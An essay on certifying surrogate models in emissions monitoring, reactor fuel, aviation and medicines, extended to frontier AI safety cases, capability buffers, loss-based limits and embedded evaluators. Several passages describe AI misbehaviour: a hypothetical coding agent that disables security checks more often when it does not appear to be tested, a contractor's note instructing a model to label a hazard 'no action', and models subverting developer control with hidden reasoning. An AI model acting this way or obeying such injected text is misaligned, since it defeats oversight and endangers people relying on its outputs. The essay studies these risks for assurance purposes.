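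## What the eight cases share and where they differ

Certification bodies have accepted surrogates for decades in some of the eight settings, and still have no workable way to approve them in others.

| Case | What the surrogate replaces | Reference | Domain | Margin | Monitor | After a change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokestack emissions | continuous gas analysers | gas measured in the stack | a range for each input, tested fuels | correction for average under-reading | range and sensor checks, regular audits | new certification test | accepted |
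| Reactor fuel | overheating fuel in a real reactor | tests on electrically heated copies | a range for each input, with data where the plant will operate | 95/95 limit | range check in the computer code | revalidation, often with new tests | accepted for fitted formulas, no machine-learned model known |
| Medicines | dissolution test on each batch | the same laboratory test | materials and settings in the calibration batches | tolerance interval | checks for unusual spectra, laboratory test as fallback | company procedures inside the approved scope, an application outside it | conditional |
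| Aircraft loads | slow simulations | accepted simulations and physical tests | designs and load cases close to tested ones | safety factor of 1.5 | recalculation of selected cases | new tests if the old ones no longer apply | conditional, no known approval on a learned surrogate alone |
| Simulated driving | some track and road tests | track and road tests | validated scenarios, within limits the maker states | no fixed size | physical tests, reports from the road | reassessment of affected parts | conditional |
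| Learned aircraft functions, such as a weight estimator | the pilot's load calculation | weighing | operational design domain | set for each use | runtime monitor | later development steps again | proposed |
| Collision avoidance | a 2.4 GB table | the table | boxes where network and table agree | none | switch to stored table entries | retraining and new checks | proposed |
| Plant shutdown | a sensor that could not survive | real overheatings, which are rare | would have to include runaway reactions | earlier trip | separate conventional trip | treated as a change to the plant | refused in practice |

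The eight cases differ more in how someone would find out about an error than in accuracy or type of model. An inspector can check an emissions model by putting a probe in the smokestack next week, but nobody can check an estimate of the temperature in a runaway reaction until one happens. Accuracy doesn't explain the last column. An emissions model can pass with an error of up to 20 percent at low concentrations, while no authority appears to have approved the collision-avoidance networks, which had about as few simulated near-collisions as the table they copy. The type of model also explains little, since a small neural network that is acceptable for a smokestack could be unacceptable in a shutdown system.

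Most of the table's rules on change also cover changes outside the model, because a new spacer grid or an ageing turbine can make even an unchanged formula wrong.

### Why a box of ranges gets weaker

Most of these domains start from a minimum and a maximum for each input, which together make a box. Suppose the data form a round cloud that just touches every side of it. With two inputs this is a circle in a square, and it fills π/4 of the square, or 78.5 percent. For any even number of inputs n, the share is

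(π/4)^(n/2) / (n/2)!

Because of the factorial, the share of the box that the ball fills shrinks quickly as inputs are added. It is 8.1 percent with six inputs, about as many as a reactor-fuel formula has, and 0.25 percent with ten. Almost all of the box is then in or near the corners, where several inputs are far from their usual values at once. A range check accepts the whole box, including these corners.

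Real data don't form a ball, and they may fill even less of the box because inputs tend to move together. The emissions model at Arkansas Eastman had 22 inputs, and with that many, the ball fills less than two billionths of the box. The regulator's approval was still reasonable because a boiler's fuel flow, air flow and steam output rise and fall together. Normal operation therefore never reaches most of the box's corners, but an accident might. If a pump fails while the power stays high, two inputs that have always moved together no longer do, though both can still be within their ranges.

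### Distance and density

An alternative is to measure how far a new input lies from the data. Kaizer and colleagues rank a domain defined by a maximum distance from the validation data above a box in their list of possible evidence, although NRC reviewers have mostly accepted the box. One obstacle is that inputs have different units, and it is not obvious how many bar of pressure are "as far" as one kilogram per second of flow.

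The Mahalanobis distance gets around this by using the spread of the data and the correlations in it. Take two inputs, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. The squared distance of a point (x, y) from the centre is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both inputs are 2 above average, d is about 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, d is about 8.9. The second combination almost never occurs in the data, even though both points are the same straight-line distance from the centre and a box that limits each input separately would accept both.

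Measuring a point's distance from the average of the data works when the data is shaped like a stretched ball. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *phepy*, tested this method on points scattered around a wavy ring. It failed because the empty middle of the ring is close to the average, so the method rated the middle as more familiar than the ring itself. A convex hull would also include the middle. Measuring the distance to the nearest few data points would avoid this mistake.

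Density-based methods measure how densely the training points are packed around an input. A kernel density estimate places a small, smooth bump on every training point and sums them, and engineers reject inputs where the total falls below a cutoff. A stray measurement can make an empty region look close to the data, but it adds little density. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies a density test devised by Schultz and colleagues to models of 33 materials properties. Schultz and colleagues counted a model as outside its domain where its error was worse than a naive model's, and found that a density cutoff could predict this accurately.

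Krumbiegel and colleagues also got much less encouraging results from a ten-dimensional example in which one input never varied in training, so that any other value of it was unfamiliar. Several common detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, missed such values. A Gaussian process did better, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. An ordinary range check would have caught every unfamiliar value, since the constant input's minimum and maximum are the same. So it makes sense to keep the range check when adding a more sophisticated detector.

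The largest recent test is on models that predict the properties of crystals. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) held back whole groups of materials, such as oxides or cubic crystals, trained neural networks on the rest, and tested whether 15 detectors could pick out the held-back group. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar material as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 264 combinations of property, network and group, the detectors scored between 0.496 and 0.531.

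The problem lay partly in the networks. The detectors used each network's internal representation of a material, and a network trained to predict stiffness may discard other information that distinguishes oxides. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on the correct labels could not use that representation to tell the groups apart.

The result is a little less bad than it looks. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the networks were no less accurate on the unfamiliar materials, so a detector that did not flag them did no harm. In the other 153, the detectors based on distance and density did better where the error had grown more. For the best of them, each doubling of the error on unfamiliar materials relative to familiar ones was associated with a rise of about 0.18 in the score. But when Yu and colleagues used the detectors to decide which predictions to withhold, the improvement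 over random choice was on average only 14 to 37 percent of what a perfect detector would have achieved.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier for a surrogate with six physical inputs than for one that models a crystal, because engineers can run the detector on the inputs themselves, before any network has discarded information. A camera image has no such short list of inputs. A certifier should probably treat a detector as another learned component, whose error rate needs testing on the kinds of unfamiliar input that could cause harm.

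### What every margin assumes

A margin also works only if errors in one direction are safe. Airbus (2022) gives the example of a surrogate that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, where overestimating the reference is safe, so engineers can add metres to the estimate. They can't add a margin to an output such as "turn left", so the collision-avoidance networks have no margin in the table and need stored entries to fall back on. A pedestrian detector needs some other protection for the same reason.

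Where a margin is possible, its size is usually based on errors in past tests. The main exception is the aircraft safety factor of 1.5. Kaizer and colleagues call it a key assumption that the test errors are a representative sample of the errors in use. They agree with earlier critics that the error of a reactor-fuel formula probably varies across its domain, but they consider the assumption reasonable as long as reviewers find no region where the formula is obviously too optimistic.

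Conformal prediction is a newer way to turn past errors into a margin with an exact guarantee. Suppose an engineer has a finished surrogate and makes 99 fresh runs of the reference. She sorts the 99 absolute errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 12 °C. Her interval for the next prediction is the surrogate's output plus or minus 12 °C.

The proof takes two lines. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors is therefore at least 95 in 100. In general, with n fresh runs and a permitted miss rate α, she takes the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

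P(next true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any surrogate and any distribution of errors, though a bad surrogate gets a wide interval. The only condition is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely.

The guarantee is weaker than a 95/95 limit in that it averages over all the sets of 99 runs she might have made. In about 44 percent of those sets, the 95th-smallest error (the fifth-largest) covers less than 95 percent of future cases. A 95/95 limit from the same 99 runs would use the second-largest error instead, so that fewer than 5 percent of sets fall short. A regulator who licenses a model based on one test campaign has good reason to want the stricter limit.

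Both versions fail if conditions change. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods, four of them conformal, on seven engineering data sets. Each method's intervals were meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. When the test data came from the same conditions as the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained it at least 94.6 percent of the time on every data set. The study then trained the methods on one set of conditions and tested them on another, for instance on concrete older than any in the training data. Average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and was 48, 56 and 75 percent for the three conformal methods among them.

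In the building heating case, the models were trained on simulated buildings with window areas of up to 25 percent and tested on buildings with 40 percent. Predictions from models based on decision trees do not change as window area rises beyond the training range, so two of these models predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre when the true average was 25.4. Conformal intervals built on tree-based models contained the true value only 3 or 4 percent of the time, because their width was right for the training buildings but they were placed too low for the test buildings.

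Intervals can be too wide to be useful even when they contain every true value. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one Gaussian process covered every test point, but its intervals were about twice as wide as the whole range of values the turbine produced. The twelfth method could withhold a prediction, and it did so 98 percent of the time on the five data sets where the test conditions lay beyond the training range. Withholding avoids an unsupported prediction, but an engineer then needs another source of answers. On the concrete data, the method gave a prediction 3 percent of the time, and the intervals for those predictions contained the true strength only 67 percent of the time.

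The most awkward result for regulators came from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian road. The models learned to convert its signals into carbon monoxide levels using data from before December, and were then tested on readings from the winter. For each input, at most 1.6 percent of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, so a range check would have passed nearly all of them. But the relation between the signals and the gas had changed, and coverage fell to between 71 and 92 percent, depending on the method. No check on the inputs alone can reliably detect that kind of change. Comparing the models' output with measurements from a proper analyser did detect it, which is the best argument for EPA's decision to keep regular audits of emissions models.

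As with tablets from one batch, independence also matters for the jet-engine data, which contain many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues set the margin using other readings from engines the model had trained on, coverage on new engines dropped by 2 to 6 percentage points.

### Failures too rare to test for

The arithmetic behind the 59 tests works for any failure rate p. The chance of n independent tests without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, must be no more than 5 percent, which for small p means

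n ≈ 3/p

Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours therefore takes the three billion hours mentioned earlier. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to accumulate them. Conformal prediction doesn't help, because an interval with a miss rate of one in a billion needs at least 999,999,999 fresh runs.

A test record provides little evidence about reliability over a period longer than the test. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, then after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours without one is only a half. An engineer who is more confident than that must have some reason besides the test.

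Regulators could license reactor-fuel formulas on test evidence largely because the rule requires a 95 percent probability that the hottest rod is safe, which a few hundred laboratory tests can establish. That many tests could not have established a failure probability of one in a billion.

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining parts. If a learned controller and a separate trip each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Testing each part takes about 3,000 demands, compared with 3 million for testing the pair directly. But suppose 5 percent of one part's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared sensor. Then both fail together about once in 20,000 demands, some fifty times as often as if the failures were independent. Confirming by test alone that shared failures are rare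 enough would still take 3 million demands. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence from the design, for instance by showing that the sensors are separate and the trip contains no learned model.

Mathematical proof can also avoid the problem, but so far it suits small networks with few inputs and a precise requirement, such as those that copy the collision-avoidance tables.

### Judging the result or controlling the process

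Certifiers disagree most about whether it matters how a model was developed. At one extreme, the NRC staff would not object to a guessed formula if it passed its tests. As well as passing tests, EASA wants the data and training to be controlled, which it calls learning assurance.

The best argument for judging results alone is that a model's origin doesn't change its predictions. A careful team can produce a bad model, and records of its work don't show how large the model's error is. An assessor can measure that error without trusting the developer. Rules about process can also exclude methods that nobody had thought of when the rules were written. However, results are easiest to judge for models that predict physical values, and Joshua Kaizer's newer framework, described in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, covers only those models.

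The best argument for controlling the process is that it affects how far a certifier can trust a test result. Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time, and the certifier wants 59 tests without a failure. The model has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 equally poor models on the same 59 tests, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. The certifier sees a perfect score in both cases and can tell them apart only from a record of how the developer used the test data.

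Because engineers infer learned functions from data, as Bezzecchi and colleagues put it, the training data serve partly as a specification. A regulator who would review a specification therefore also has reason to review the data. Where the permitted failure rate is too low to verify by testing, evidence about the development process may be most of what is available. The argument is weakest here, because nobody can convert a well-kept training log into a failure rate.

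In practice, regulators that focus on results also set rules about process, and the reverse is true too. EPA makes developers finish training before the certification test, and the NRC staff want separate validation data. EASA, which focuses on process, also requires a final test on data the model has never seen. They differ over a model with excellent results but no records of how it was made, which the NRC staff's reasoning would accept if the validation was sound and EASA's would not. Even in aviation, the requirements for judging results are unfinished. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) found no clear definition in the industry's plans of a certifiable validation for an industrial surrogate, and proposed a statistical procedure to fill the gap.

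Judging a model by its results works well when someone can measure the true value directly, when the inputs are few enough for tests to cover the conditions of use, and when audits are frequent enough to catch an error before it does much harm. Emissions models usually have direct measurements and frequent audits. Reactor-fuel formulas have few inputs and good laboratory measurements but no audit in the reactor, so the NRC staff put a great deal of effort into checking where in the input range the test data lie. Developers of the collision-avoidance networks can check the networks against every entry in the table, and if they do, how they trained the networks hardly matters.

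Control over the development process matters more for a camera that looks for other aircraft than for a soft sensor in a shutdown system. The camera's images contain millions of pixels, so no test set can cover all the possible inputs, and the first serious error may be a collision. The soft sensor has few inputs, but it lacks measurements from the conditions that matter. Good development records wouldn't supply those measurements, so a separate trip is the better safeguard.

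These features don't follow the boundaries between industries. The helicopter weight estimator and the camera both fall under EASA's proposed rules, but the estimator has five or six inputs, and a mechanic can check it by weighing the helicopter. If the operator did that every month, a certifier could reasonably ask for fewer records of how the engineers trained the estimator.

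## How far the precedent carries over to frontier AI

Each surrogate described so far does one job, such as estimating a gas concentration or choosing a turn. Frontier AI models, such as the leading large language models and the agents built on them, are the most capable general-purpose models, and people use them for thousands of jobs. How far the eight cases apply to frontier AI depends on whether a certifier is approving a surrogate that a frontier model wrote, a plant in which a frontier model does one narrow task, or the frontier model itself.

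| | Surrogate written by a frontier model | Frontier model doing one narrow task | Frontier model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | same as for any surrogate | an expert's answer in each case | none for most uses |
| Bounded domain | yes | outputs yes, inputs only partly | no |
| Measurable error | yes | yes, on a sample of real cases | only on tests that someone has written |
| Fallback | the reference or a separate safeguard | a person or conventional software | restricting or withdrawing the model, unless its weights are public |
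| Stable version | yes | if the operator controls the version | changes during training and often after release |

### A formula written overnight

Suppose the engineer with the hot pipe asks an AI agent to build her surrogate. The agent runs the simulation, tries 1,000 formulas overnight and gives her the best one. The formula then stays fixed, and she can test it like any other. The NRC staff would accept even a guessed formula if it were properly validated, so they would have little reason to object that an AI wrote this one.

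The number of attempts matters, though, because poor formulas can pass by luck. If all 1,000 fail 5 percent of the time, nearly 50 of them should get through the usual 59 tests without a failure. A certifier who knows how many formulas the agent tried can ask for more tests, choosing n so that

1,000 × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives 194 tests. Even a million formulas would need only 328. Only 59 are needed if they are kept back until the agent has settled on one formula.

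Keeping the test data from an AI agent takes some care. The agent may be able to open the file that holds the data, or its underlying model may have already trained on them, since many of the reactor-fuel measurements have been public for years. New measurements, made after the formula is fixed, avoid both problems. The engineer should also not let the agent write the only program that checks the formula, because if the agent confuses litres per second with litres per minute in both the formula and the program, the check will still pass.

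With these precautions, nearly all of the precedent carries over, but testing won't speed up as much as writing formulas. An agent might fit a formula for a new spacer grid in an hour, but testing that formula still requires heated-rod experiments in a laboratory.

### Sorting notes in a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant uses a language model to read the operators' shift notes and sort them into "no action", "inspect this week" and "inspect now". The reference for each note is an experienced engineer's reading of it. Ordinary software can reject any output other than these three.

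The plant can measure the model's error, but not quickly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent notes, the plant needs to test it on about 300 urgent notes without a miss. If operators write 40 notes a day and 1 percent are urgent, collecting 300 urgent notes takes about two years. Archived notes would help if the plant still runs in much the same way.

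A good average score can hide unreliable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four that are closely related. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Much of that drop may be arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time are all right only 88.5 percent of the time.

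The same five models got at least one answer right in every family. Which score matters depends on the plant. If four operators report the same leaking seal in different words, one "inspect now" is enough to send someone to look, but the model has to get all four right if the notes describe different leaks.

These scores aren't error rates for shift notes, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a wrong answer would be, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the plant could use the same method and test each note in several wordings. The statistics would count all the wordings of a note as one note, like tablets from one batch.

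The inputs are harder to bound than the outputs, because text has no minimum and maximum. A note can also contain instructions, so a contractor who wants to hide a mistake could add a line telling the model to choose "no action", and the model might follow it. Tests on notes without such instructions don't measure how often this would work. With only three possible outputs, the worst result is a wrong label. That is a good reason not to let the same model operate valves, since it could then do more than mislabel a note.

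The plant also needs a fallback, so it should keep its regular inspections and its independent shutdown system. Some regulators may still refuse. For example, the draft European rules for drug factories would exclude generative models from critical uses. If the plant rents the model over the internet, the developer may change or retire it, and the plant then has to test again. The plant can avoid this by holding a copy of the weights.

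### Safety cases for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model may write poems, edit payroll software and answer chemistry questions. No measurement or table gives the right output for all of these, so nobody can compute an overall error. Developers have instead tried to argue that the model won't cause a catastrophe.

In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed making this argument as a safety case. Clymer et al. were concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Both justified the idea partly by pointing to industries that already use safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute then drafted example cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies.

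In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that proposals for frontier AI safety cases use the term but leave out much of the method. An aircraft maker builds its safety case from decisions made throughout design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The frontier AI proposals mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and rely heavily on tests that fail to find a problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers should identify hazards before training, reduce them at each stage and keep the case up to date until they retire the model.

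*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

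One common argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this an inability argument and apply an established engineering method to work out how much confidence such cases deserve. The argument is attractive because it makes the model's intentions irrelevant, but it stops being valid as models improve.

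*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for situations where no correct answer is available or the model keeps changing. Its argument types include comparative ones, such as a developer could use to argue that a new model is hardly worse than the last one. But if each release is allowed to raise the rate of harmful answers by 10 percent, ten releases can multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. EASA's concern about many small changes to an aircraft applies here too.

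The usual risk calculation is also hard to apply. An accident every 500 years was acceptable at the chemical plant because the damage from each one was limited. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity looks infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. This doesn't help much, because no effort is disproportionate to an infinite loss, and someone still has to decide how small a chance is acceptable.

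### A buffer in place of a margin

Developers who rely on an inability argument need to know when it is about to fail. They therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and may set a warning level below each one. The gap between the two is a safety buffer.

Suppose a developer decides that a model able to complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks needs much stronger security, and sets the warning level at 40. The 20-point buffer has to cover any improvement before the next test and any ability the last test failed to reveal. If scores rise by 4 points a month and the developer tests every three months, improvement can use up 12 points, which leaves 8 for undetected ability.

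A model now completes 38 tasks, just below the warning level. Another team gives it better tools and more attempts, and it completes 53. The first result was 15 tasks too low, almost twice what the buffer allowed for. After three more months of improvement, the model could complete 65 tasks, and the developer would have had no warning.

Like an engineering margin, the buffer is an allowance on the safe side of a limit. A reactor-fuel developer calculates the margin from hundreds of differences between the formula's predictions and laboratory measurements. An AI developer can't do this, because nobody has measured a model's full ability. A better test may reveal that an earlier result was too low, but it can't rule out that the model can do more. The developer could use these shortfalls from older models as a rough guide, though newer models may have larger ones.

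The unit of measurement is also a problem. Ten degrees is the same temperature difference anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. A rise from 40 to 50 on a test may therefore be a much larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 50 to 60, and a fixed buffer could cover the improvement from several new models or only part of the improvement from one.

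Anthropic's early warning threshold has already caused a disagreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the company's reporting on the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. An inspector can repeat a calculation to confirm that a reactor's safety ratio has fallen below its limit, whereas these expert reviewers, even with extensive access to internal data, could say only that a crossing was plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so the problem may get worse.

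An AI company that approaches a safety threshold often also writes the rules about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising its safety framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The revision may well improve the rules, and engineering limits change too, but a smokestack operator can't revise EPA's 10 percent limit.

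### When testing changes the result

Unlike a fuel rod, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that the company's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

Suppose a coding agent disables a security check in 2 percent of real jobs, but in only 0.1 percent of jobs that look like tests. If 95 percent of the developer's test jobs look like tests, the rate in testing is

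0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195 percent

In 1,000 tests, the developer would typically see two cases and conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.63 percent. In 10,000 tests, she would see about 20, and her upper limit would drop to about 0.29 percent, which is further from the true rate of 2 percent.

A 95/95 limit would fail in the same way. But an AI developer can check records of the agent's real jobs, much as the EPA audits plants in operation, and those records contain the behaviour that matters. This works only if reviewers can recognise a bad action in the records, which is easy when the agent has disabled a security check and much harder when it has produced a subtly misleading research result.

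### A yardstick that developers can shift

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Developers would then use loss as a proxy for capability, much as engineers use a surrogate in place of a measurement.

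In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

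But loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the approximate losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
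|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Loss was a better guide to ability when most of a model's ability came from pretraining. The relation between the proxy and the real quantity has since changed, as it did for the air-quality sensor in winter.

Loss is also easy to game. According to oaoage, developers can shift it by changing the training setup or the evaluation format, and a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. EPA could guard against a milder version of this incentive at power plants by requiring a month of parallel measurements, because an analyser measures the gas itself. Anthropic proposes combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring. That makes gaming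 harder, but none of them is a direct measurement like the analyser's.

### Assessors inside the company

In the eight cases, an assessor who doubts the developer's evidence can usually ask for more and withhold approval until it arrives. Frontier developers have recently given outsiders more access, but not the power to withhold approval until they get the evidence they ask for.

As late as September 2026, outside testing of frontier models could be quite limited. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 by running five tasks during ten business days of API access. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR did not aim to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in the company's policies.

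Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer is still using the model internally. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases. Evaluators working inside the company could see training records, monitoring systems and earlier versions of the model.

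In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require some redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which analyses the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its pilot.

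| Assessor | Access | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | employee-like | some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six people for four months, within an agreed scope | redactions, and no publishing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks with a handful of models | redactions, and nothing published about internal-only models |

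METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Nuclear and drug regulators also see trade secrets that the public doesn't, but the public can rely on these regulators partly because they can refuse approval. Readers of METR's report have to trust its judgement without that reassurance.

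Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's plan looks most like an engineering review, because it breaks a general worry into claims that evidence can support. The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that none has occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no subversion in tests or records means much less if the reasoning can stay hidden. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite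 finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law, signed in July 2026, differs in this respect from similar laws in California and New York, which don't require such audits. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, not how capable the model is or whether the safeguards are adequate. If the developer promised a hacking test before each release, the auditor can confirm that the test took place, but the developer would pass even if the test was weak. EASA also emphasizes process, but it sets the objectives itself.

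### Whether the comparison misleads

Some critics think safety cases do harm in frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The concern is reasonable, because a developer that sets out to show its model is safe has a motive to stop investigating once the argument seems complete. A diagram borrowed from the nuclear industry can also make a guess look like a calculation, whereas nuclear safety cases are supported by laboratory tests and reviewed by a regulator.

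Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers know this failure well and call it "paper safety". They recommend borrowing more of the engineering method, starting with hazards and gathering evidence throughout development. They are probably right that this would produce better safety cases, but it would not provide a reference or a bounded domain, and the statistical parts of the precedent require both.

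The precedent helps frontier developers much less than critics of the comparison fear, because it includes refusals that people who cite it in favour of frontier safety cases tend to leave out. Aviation authorities do not appear to have approved even a small, frozen network for safety-related use on board a certified aircraft. A general-purpose model that anyone can use for anything would probably fall into Class III of ISO/IEC's 2024 report, for which there is no accepted method in any role that could affect a safety function.

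A certifier could approve uses instead of models, as the FDA does when it assesses a model for one stated purpose. A tool that sorts shift notes might then be approved while the model behind it had no certificate. But approving uses would not cover misuse of the model, or anything it does inside the developer's own company before release. A chemical reactor has a shutdown valve in case its controller fails completely. For an AI agent with access to its developer's computers, the equivalent safeguards would have to be limits on what the agent can reach and monitoring it can't alter. The developer would have to show that both still hold against a model that is better at finding security flaws than the people who built the safeguards.
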